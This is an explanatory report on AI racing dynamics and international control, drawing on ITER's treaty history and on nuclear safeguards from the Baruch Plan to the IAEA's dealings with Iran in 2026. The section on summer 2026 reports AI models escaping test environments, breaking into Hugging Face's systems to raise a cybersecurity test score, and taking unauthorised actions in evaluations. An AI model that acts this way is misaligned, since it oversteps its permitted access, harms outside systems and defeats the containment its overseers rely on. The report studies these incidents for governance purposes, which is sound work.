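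Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, though this result was statistically weaker.

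Because the researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, another experiment needs to confirm them. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could affect everybody. People playing for small sums are also a poor stand-in for a government, or for a company with a board and billions of dollars at stake. Still, players copied their opponents' risky choices, which one would expect if rivals wear down each other's caution step by step, as Armstrong and colleagues suppose.

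### What people at the companies say

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The signatories fear that this could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results.

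Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories asked only for the means to slow down later and did not call on any company to slow down now. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatures the next day. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August. In an early count, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. xAI, SpaceX's AI business, was notably absent.

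The signatories wrote that every company and every country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They are well placed to know about the companies, and the admission is awkward for their employers. However, they do not name any safety test that a company shortened or skipped because of a competitor. They also have something to gain from common rules. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports Bueno de Mesquita's view that companies may support regulation because it spares them from keeping up with less careful rivals. Other critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already ahead.

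The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, and a country may hesitate to adopt safety rules if it thinks others will not adopt them. These are good reasons to expect companies and countries to cut corners on safety, but they do not show how often it happens.

### The incidents of summer 2026

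The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The models were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta had also seen models escape during internal testing, and the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own cyber tests.

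These incidents are strong evidence that companies are building systems they cannot reliably contain. A single company with no rivals could have made the same mistakes, so the incidents are only weak evidence that competition makes AI more dangerous. To blame competition, we would need to know that somebody had seen the weakness in the test environment and left it there to save time.

### A company that slowed down alone

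OpenAI's partial pause in training suggests that a company can slow down by itself while a competitor carries on. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, were still on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Days earlier, its closest rival, Anthropic, had said that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

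OpenAI (2026) reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop despite competitive pressure, but not that the pressure is weak. Both followed failures in OpenAI's own systems, which gave the company strong reasons to stop. The August pause was also partial, since smaller training runs continued. Together the pauses lasted less than a month, although some of the largest runs stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI was far enough ahead of Chinese companies to pause for a few weeks without much fear that one of them would overtake it, and the competitors most likely to benefit were American.

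### Which rivalry matters more?

In Gan's model, which does not include China, three companies competing for the same customers are enough to produce the race, so a rule that bound only American companies could relieve much of the pressure. Lawmakers behind state AI safety laws proposed something similar in September 2026, when they called on the frontier companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). Such a deal would not need Beijing's consent, though one of the OpenAI employees who signed the July letter warned that it could conflict with antitrust law.

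However, Axios reports that American companies and officials also fear that China will take the lead if they slow down. That fear gives them an argument against a domestic rule even when their closest competitors are other American companies. The argument would be weak against a rule that delayed them by a few weeks. But the common rule in Gan's scenario adds more than four years, many times the American lead. If the danger requires anything like that much delay, American companies that slowed down enough would give China time to pass them, unless Chinese companies slowed down too.

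## How was ITER set up, and how has it performed?

Rival governments have been building ITER together for almost two decades, and its members still include the United States and Russia. The project is about nineteen years behind its original schedule and has cost several times what its founders expected.

Inside the tokamak, operators will heat deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to about 150 million degrees. At that temperature, electrons separate from their nuclei, turning the gas into a plasma, and some of the nuclei fuse and release energy. No solid container could hold plasma this hot, so magnetic fields keep it away from the walls. Coils around the chamber produce one field, an electric current through the plasma produces another, and the two combine into a spiral.

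ITER must produce 500 megawatts of fusion power, ten times what the heaters put into the plasma. It aims to sustain this power in pulses of 400 seconds (ITER, 2024). About a fifth of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion stays in the plasma as heat. At full power that would be 100 megawatts, twice what the heaters supply, so the plasma would mostly heat itself, as it would have to in a power station. The tenfold ratio excludes the electricity that runs the rest of the plant, which may be another 300 megawatts during operation, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

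### From secret research to a shared design

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began their fusion research in secret. Fusion also powers the hydrogen bomb, and neutrons from a fusion reactor could have made plutonium for bombs. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb programme, surprised British scientists by describing Soviet fusion experiments in a lecture at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. The United States and Britain declassified the rest of their fusion reactor research in time for a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958, where all three countries showed their work.

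By then secrecy was protecting very little, because plasma escaped from every machine almost immediately and none of the machines was useful as a weapon.

Openness soon benefited fusion research. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported that a tokamak in Moscow had held a much hotter plasma than Western machines could. Western physicists doubted the report, so a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow in 1969, measured the temperature and confirmed the result. Laboratories in other countries then began building tokamaks.

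The first attempt at a common design was the International Tokamak Reactor, or INTOR. From the end of 1978, the IAEA hosted workshops in Vienna for scientists from Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States, who did most of the work at home and met to compare results. The studies continued for about a decade, through some of the worst years of the late Cold War. They produced a reactor concept and a long list of unsolved problems, but no government offered to build the reactor.

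ITER gained political backing at the Geneva summit in November 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued a joint statement calling for the widest practicable cooperation on fusion. The statement did not commit either government to building anything. SpaceWar dates the start of ITER from this meeting, but fusion scientists had already been working together for years.

The same four parties produced a concept for ITER between 1988 and 1990, and began detailed engineering in 1992 with design teams in Germany, Japan and the United States. They agreed to share the design work, but each was free to decide later whether to help build the reactor. In 1998 they finished a design for a 1,500-megawatt machine, which the governments considered too expensive. The US Congress cut off funding, and the United States left. Europe, Japan and Russia continued with a smaller design at about half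 the cost. They finished it in 2001, and it is essentially the machine now under construction.

The United States returned in 2003. China and South Korea joined in the same year, and India at the end of 2005.

### The contest over the site

The new members joined during a dispute over where to build the reactor. Europe offered Cadarache in southern France, and Japan offered Rokkasho, in the north of its main island. When ministers met in December 2003, China and Russia supported the French site, while the United States and South Korea supported the Japanese one. This three-to-three split stalled the project for eighteen months.

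Europe ended the deadlock by compensating Japan. Ministers meeting in Moscow on 28 June 2005 chose Cadarache. In return, Japan got about a fifth of the staff posts while paying roughly a tenth of the cost, and Japanese companies got some of the manufacturing that would otherwise have gone to Europe. Europe also agreed to support a Japanese candidate for Director-General and to help pay for other fusion facilities in Japan, including a research centre at Rokkasho.

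Ministers from the seven parties signed the treaty at the Elysée Palace in Paris on 21 November 2006. They handed the documents to the IAEA for safekeeping, as *Nations Sign Nuclear Fusion Reactor Pact* (2006) describes. The treaty came into force on 24 October 2007.

### What the members agreed to

ITER was set up by a treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The European member is formally Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which is also the "Host Party". Each member sends up to four representatives to the ITER Council, which normally meets twice a year.

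The Council needs a unanimous vote to appoint the Director-General, set the total budget, change the cost shares or admit a new member. For the annual budget and most other business, the members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, hold a vote weighted by their contributions. Decisions about safety and licensing also need Euratom's agreement. A single member can therefore block an increase in the total budget, but not necessarily an annual budget.

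Members cover their shares of the construction cost mostly by supplying parts. Europe's share is nearly half. Each member has a Domestic Agency that orders its parts, usually from domestic companies. India's agency, for example, had signed 50 contracts with companies and research organizations by the end of 2024, according to ITER's (2025) annual report. The members agreed on a value for each part in advance, and if a part costs more than that to make, the member that promised it pays the difference.

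Governments like in-kind contributions because the money supports jobs at home and their own engineers learn to make the parts, but the Director-General has to ensure the quality of components that other people have ordered. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma, consists of nine sectors of 440 tonnes each. South Korea was originally going to make two and Europe seven. In 2016 they reassigned two of Europe's sectors to South Korea, so the final split was four for South Korea and five for Europe. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported the arrival of the last one in October 2026.

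The rules on intellectual property distinguish between what a member invents for ITER and what it already had.

- If a member invents something while working on ITER, it owns the invention but must let the others use it free of charge in publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them a licence for commercial fusion, on terms at least as good as it gives anyone else.
- If a member builds its existing technology into a part, and ITER needs that technology to build, run or repair the machine, the others may use it free of charge in publicly funded fusion research. Trade secrets are an exception. The ITER Organization can use them to build, run and repair the reactor, but must keep them confidential. Other members are entitled only to the owner's "best efforts" to license the secret or sell them the same part.

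These licences continue if a member leaves. ITER's members have therefore promised to share a lot, but they never agreed to give each other their most valuable manufacturing secrets.

Members may use what they make or receive under the treaty only for peaceful purposes, and may not pass it to anyone who would use it for weapons. The restriction does not cover technology that a member develops separately. To enforce the restriction, members promise only to take "appropriate measures" and to consult each other about problems. National export controls still apply, so a government can refuse to send a part or design if its law forbids the export.

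If ITER's members have a dispute, they must first try to negotiate a settlement. Either side can then ask the Council's chair to mediate. The chair must hold a meeting within 30 days, finish mediating within another 60 and recommend a solution. Arbitration is possible only if both sides agree to it, and no court can impose a settlement.

### Leaving, and running out of time

No member could leave during the treaty's first ten years. Since October 2017, any member except Euratom has been able to give notice, and its membership ends at the close of the following financial year. A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction. If it leaves after operation has begun, it also owes its share of the cost of dismantling the reactor.

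This makes ITER much harder to leave than it was in the 1990s, when the United States could withdraw from the design work. The US Senate tried and failed to withdraw again in 2014 and 2015, according to Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022). The treaty did not yet allow any member to leave then. But a member that stays can still do a lot of damage by paying late or holding back parts, and the treaty has no court to force it to pay.

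The ITER treaty lasts 35 years, until October 2042, and reserves the last five for shutting the reactor down safely, unless France agrees to a shorter period. On the current schedule, ITER will not begin its deuterium-tritium experiments until 2039, about two years after the shutdown phase is due to begin.

The Council can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but every member must agree, and they must decide by October 2036. Even with the full extension and the normal shutdown period, ITER would have only about eight years for the experiments that are its main purpose. A longer extension would require a treaty amendment ratified by all seven members.

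### The French regulator

ITER's legal immunities do not exempt it from French nuclear safety law, so France's nuclear safety authority, now called ASNR, can stop work on the project even though it belongs to seven governments.

In early 2022, ITER was preparing to weld sections of the vacuum vessel together, a step that is hard to undo. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that France's nuclear safety authority briefly halted assembly over concerns about radiation shielding. The authority also questioned slight distortions in the steel sections and the load on the concrete slab beneath the reactor. The ITER Council could not overrule the authority.

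ITER (2026) announced in June that the regulator, ASNR, had also agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which the Council expects to save time and money.

### Cost and delay

In 2006 the negotiators expected construction to cost €4.7 billion over ten years and operation another €5 billion over twenty. A US diplomatic cable on the signing, published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, gives a total cost of about $10 billion and an expected start of operations by 2015.

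By 2022 the total budget was between €35 billion and €40 billion, according to Leonardo Biagioni of Fusion for Energy, the agency that manages Europe's contribution. Two years later ITER's Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, announced a new schedule and said the delay would cost another €5 billion. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, up €4.2 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*). The €25.8 billion is more than five times the 2006 estimate for building the whole reactor, and inflation explains only part of the increase.

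Any figure for ITER's total cost is an estimate, because each member pays its own manufacturers in its own currency and ITER records the agreed value of each part instead of what it cost to make.

| Milestone | Expected in 2006 | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | By 2015 | 2025 (brief test) | 2034 (start of research) |
| Full plasma current | Not given in the cable | 2033 | 2036 |
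| Deuterium-tritium operation | Not given in the cable | 2035 | 2039 |

The 2024 plan postponed first operation by nine years, which Physics World called a decade-long delay. ITER prefers to say that the important milestones slipped by three or four years. That is reasonable, because the test planned for 2025 would have used a current of 100,000 amperes, less than one per cent of the full 15 million, and engineers would then have spent years adding the missing parts. Under the new plan, they will install more of those parts before switching the machine on, and then do 27 months of research. But the plan also removes an early test of whether the basic machine worked.

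### What caused the delays

At its July 2024 press conference, ITER blamed its delays partly on the pandemic, which had closed factories and disrupted shipping. It also admitted that some parts had been harder to make than expected, that its planning had been too optimistic, and that it had had quality problems in design, manufacturing and "project culture". In its 2022 annual report, ITER identified defects in the vacuum vessel sectors and in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the very cold magnets. The repairs delayed assembly far longer than the regulator's halt did.

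By 2016 the members had already moved first operation from 2015 to 2025. That ten-year delay is about half of the total, and the pandemic can't explain it.

An outside review traced some of ITER's problems to the way the members had organized the work. The treaty requires the Council to appoint an independent management assessor every two years, with full access to ITER's staff and records. In 2013 a team led by William Madia, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, did the assessment. It called for a realistic schedule, less bureaucracy, a new Director-General, and shared goals for the central organization and the Domestic Agencies. Bernard Bigot became Director-General in 2015 and set up a board that brought the agency heads into joint decisions and a reserve fund to pay for design changes.

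Biagioni, who works for one of the agencies, made a similar criticism in 2022. He told Science|Business that political crises and tensions affect how quickly the members can make decisions or change direction.

It is hard to tell how much of the overrun comes from dividing the work among seven members, because no single owner has built the same machine. Large experimental machines built by one country often run late too. The defects in the vessel might have occurred anywhere, but a single owner could have ordered all nine sectors from one factory and would not have needed an agreement between two members to move some of the work.

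### Where the project stands at the end of 2026

ITER has kept to its new schedule so far. ITER (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of the 2024 plan and had spent less than expected. Assembly has also sped up. The reactor's core consists of nine modules, each containing one vessel sector, two large magnets and a thermal shield. Workers installed the sixth module in July 2026, almost six months early.

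Workers installed the seventh module on 25 and 26 November, according to *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*, a report from China's Xinhua news agency (罗, 2026). They had to lower it 30 metres into a gap between two others, with about five centimetres to spare on each side. All the large parts of the core are now on site, and ITER expects to install the last two modules by the middle of 2027. The next step is to weld the sectors into a closed ring.

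Funding has become a more urgent problem for ITER than engineering. *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a letter from the EU staff union Renouveau & Démocratie, describes messages that ITER's managers sent to employees after the June Council meeting. The managers expected a shortfall of about €170 million a year, or 20 per cent of the organization's income. They planned to cut 6 to 8 per cent of staff posts and postpone work on about twenty systems, most of which could wait without delaying the start of research.

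The union opposes the cuts, so its letter gives one side of the dispute, but its figures come from the managers' messages. ITER's press release on the same meeting does not mention the shortfall. The managers hoped to resume the postponed work "once funding is restored", which suggests that at least one member was paying less than planned, though the letter does not name one. The European Commission has since proposed funding for ITER in the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, according to *欧盟发布首份核聚变能源战略* (张 and 朱, 2026).

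### What ITER has delivered

ITER has not yet produced any plasma, so its achievements are in manufacturing and engineering. The most impressive are the D-shaped magnets that surround the chamber. Together they weigh more than 6,000 tonnes and can store 41 gigajoules of energy. The previous record holder, a magnet at CERN, weighs 370 tonnes and stores about 1.1 gigajoules.

Factories in China, Europe, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States all made superconducting cable for these magnets, to a common specification. One supplier could probably have made it more cheaply, but the members wanted their own industries to learn how, and in this case the treaty achieved that.

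ITER has also begun to share what it knows with private fusion companies. It released its simulation software as open source and planned to publish the first volume of a design handbook by the end of 2025.

### Russia after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the hardest political test ITER has faced since construction began. The European Union excluded Russia from its main research programmes, and CERN moved to end its cooperation with Russia. In June 2022 the White House announced that the United States would wind down research with Russian state institutions, but it had no authority to remove Russia, a founding member, from ITER, as Ambrose reported for the American Physical Society.

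Russia kept its seat and its share of the work. EU sanctions contain an exception for ITER, which needed superconducting material and a 200-tonne ring magnet for the top of the machine from Russia. Science|Business reported that the magnet had been due in spring 2022. *Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion project* (2022) reports that it left Saint Petersburg on 1 November.

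Biagioni had warned that transport sanctions would probably delay the project, while an ITER spokesman said the war had had "remarkably little effect". Later events mostly support the spokesman. In 2024, Barabaschi acknowledged difficulties with shipping and administration but did not list the war among the reasons for the new schedule.

The treaty helped keep Russia in ITER. Andersen (2026), in *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*, points out that a member can leave but the others can't expel it. Some ties with Russia have even grown. In June 2026 ITER signed a cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, and Russia's science minister visited the site in July.

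Some critics think Russia's continued membership of ITER is a failure. European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) calls ITER a sanctions exception that benefits the aggressor, and argues that membership gives Russia access to technology with possible military uses. Several members of the European Parliament have asked whether the EU plans to end its dependence on Russia's part in the project. The treaty bans military use of what Russia receives through ITER, but the other members have no inspectors to check that it complies.

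## How was nuclear energy brought under international control?

The first detailed American plan would have given an international authority ownership of every dangerous nuclear facility in the world, but it failed within a year. The United States and the Soviet Union later settled for a system of inspections, which applies in full only to countries without nuclear weapons.

### A world monopoly on dangerous work

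In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, a committee under Dean Acheson of the US State Department asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired the group, and its best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist whose laboratory had designed the bomb. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

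The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. The plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to guess how the owner meant to use them. A single large enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a dreary job. They also thought that inspectors who did no research would fall behind, and might not recognise a factory using an unfamiliar process.

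They proposed dividing nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It would also do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do the rest under licence, including most research and running power reactors on fuel from the Authority.

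This would make inspection much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine is a violation, and inspectors don't need to determine what the uranium is for. The proposed AI consortium MAGIC relies on the same reasoning, since any large training run outside its facility would be illegal.

The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. If a government seized the ones on its territory, other countries would have a clear warning and plants of their own to fall back on.

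The plan depended on geologists being able to keep track of the world's uranium, but prospectors later found it in many unexpected places. It also depended on engineers being able to "denature" nuclear fuel, making it useless for bombs but still good for reactors. Experts at the time believed this was technically possible, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that it is not.

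### Baruch's plan and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and changed the consultants' plan, leaving more of the mining to private companies and adding punishments for violations. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debates. He therefore wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator.

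Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan, which would ban atomic weapons first and arrange how to check the ban later.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority | Each country |
| Who punishes violators | Left open | The United Nations, with no veto | Each country under its own laws |
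| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a late stage, with no date | Once controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

In July Gromyko said that the Security Council could impose sanctions too, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. But the Soviet Union would have kept its veto on the Council. Gromyko also told the other delegates that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

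### The veto and the order of steps

The veto took up much of the debate, though it probably mattered little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both criticised Baruch's insistence on removing it for nuclear violations. If inspectors caught a great power building bombs, the only serious response would be to threaten war, and a Security Council veto could not prevent a war.

The order of steps was a much harder problem. Baruch wanted a survey of the world's uranium at the start, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its deposits while the United States went on making bombs. The consultants had offered a similar arrangement to reassure Americans. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* points out in its chapter on the transition that the United States would still have its plants at home if the plan broke down halfway.

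Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, understood how this looked from Moscow. He told Truman that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the Americans did not know, which was how far its scientists had got and how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue the process. Gromyko's proposed sequence was just as one-sided, because the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone knew whether the controls worked.

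On 30 December 1946, the Commission voted 10-0 for a report based on Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote, but Kihss's assessment was too hopeful, since Gromyko soon attacked international ownership as well. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council.

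### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses his papers to follow Soviet policy during the talks. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union was losing the argument because it seemed to oppose all verification. A few weeks later Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies. The proposal made political sense for a government that wanted to criticise the American plan and had no intention of stopping its own programme, though it also looks like a concession. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

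American support was weak too. Many officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army in Europe. They also expected the United States to be the only country with atomic weapons for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too backward to catch up quickly, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Inspection would have been difficult even if both governments had been more willing. Inspectors would have needed to travel widely in the Soviet Union and find every nuclear plant to reassure Washington. Their findings would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have satisfied one side without threatening the other.

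They warn against drawing too much from a single case and list several differences between nuclear energy and AI. For example, governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead in AI. They also suggest that a deal would have been easier between equals, because each side could have given up the same thing. The United States and China are closer in AI models than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear bombs in 1946. But a freeze on compute at today's levels would preserve a large American lead, and China could object to it much as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan.

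### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

By the end of 1953 both superpowers had nuclear arsenals, and a world monopoly was no longer possible. On 8 December President Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan, known as "Atoms for Peace", to the United Nations General Assembly. Governments would give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. The plan did not require governments to hand over any plants or limit their weapons.

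The Statute that created the IAEA took effect in July 1957. It charged the agency with helping countries use nuclear energy and checking that they did not use this help for military purposes. A Board of Governors, which now has 35 members, supervises the inspections, and no country has a veto on it. The agency never became the large fuel bank Eisenhower had imagined, because countries preferred to buy fuel from one another.

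At first the IAEA inspected only the reactors and materials that a government had agreed to place under safeguards. The same government could build another reactor and keep inspectors out. Promoting nuclear energy could also help countries develop nuclear explosives. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

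The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree on limits for other countries than for themselves. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

- Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.
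- The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to help others get one. They also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.
- Every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those with the technology should help the rest.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

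In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, but so are American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which might otherwise have wanted their own bombs.

### How safeguards work

About 180 countries have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The inspectors' main task is to detect promptly if a country diverts enough nuclear material for a bomb.

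1. The government declares what nuclear material it has and where. It also sends the designs of its nuclear facilities, and inspectors check the buildings against them.
2. Each facility keeps accounts of the material that enters and leaves, and regularly measures what is actually there.
3. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras, so that they can tell later whether anyone has moved material between visits.
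4. Inspectors visit to compare the accounts with the material, take samples, and examine the seals and recordings.
5. If they find a serious problem that the government cannot explain, the Director General reports it to the Board of Governors.
6. If the Board finds that the country has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material with which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction, makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium and at least 20 per cent of highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium, so the IAEA's figure leaves little room for error.

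The time limits depend on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within about a month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

The accounting works like a shop's stocktake. If a storage site starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If the operators find only 109 kg, the missing kilogram is called "material unaccounted for". It may be a measurement error, or somebody may have taken it.

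Measurement errors are a serious problem at the biggest plants. If a factory separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The accounts alone could not show that nobody had stolen enough for a bomb, so inspectors there depend heavily on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

People who want an IAEA for AI usually propose counting compute instead of kilograms.

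### What Iraq and North Korea showed

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had not visited. Those inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but had few means of finding out whether it was complete.

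The second round of inspections worked much better. By the late 1990s the IAEA had dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme, and in March 2003 its Director General told the Security Council that he had found no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators eventually reached the same conclusion.

North Korea is a better example of successful detection. In 1992 it declared a tiny amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated on a single occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. Inspectors asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the IAEA's Board reported the case to the Security Council.

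Detection did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for about eight years, then collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The IAEA responded to Iraq and North Korea with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement. Its Board approved the standard text in 1997. A country that accepts the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, its nuclear fuel research and any factories that make parts such as centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of nuclear material. About 140 countries apply the protocol, but it is voluntary, and a government that plans to cheat can refuse to sign or stop cooperating.

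### Iran

Iran concealed an enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group revealed it in 2002. It signed the Additional Protocol the next year but never ratified it, and it stopped applying the protocol in 2006, when the Board reported the case to the Security Council. Under a deal with six powers in 2015, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and agreed to apply the protocol again. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran then began to exceed the limits. In 2021 it stopped applying the protocol and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent typical of weapons.

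On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, but neither could veto the decision. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began. This stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

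Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Nuclear facilities came under fire again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

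At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that his critics were blaming the victim for the results of the attacks, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

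Until 2025, inspectors could still give other governments a fairly detailed picture of Iran's declared uranium, but they could not make Iran give it up or stop other countries from attacking it. Governments with something to hide may now fear, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, that opening a site to inspectors makes it easier to bomb.

### Shared ownership among allies

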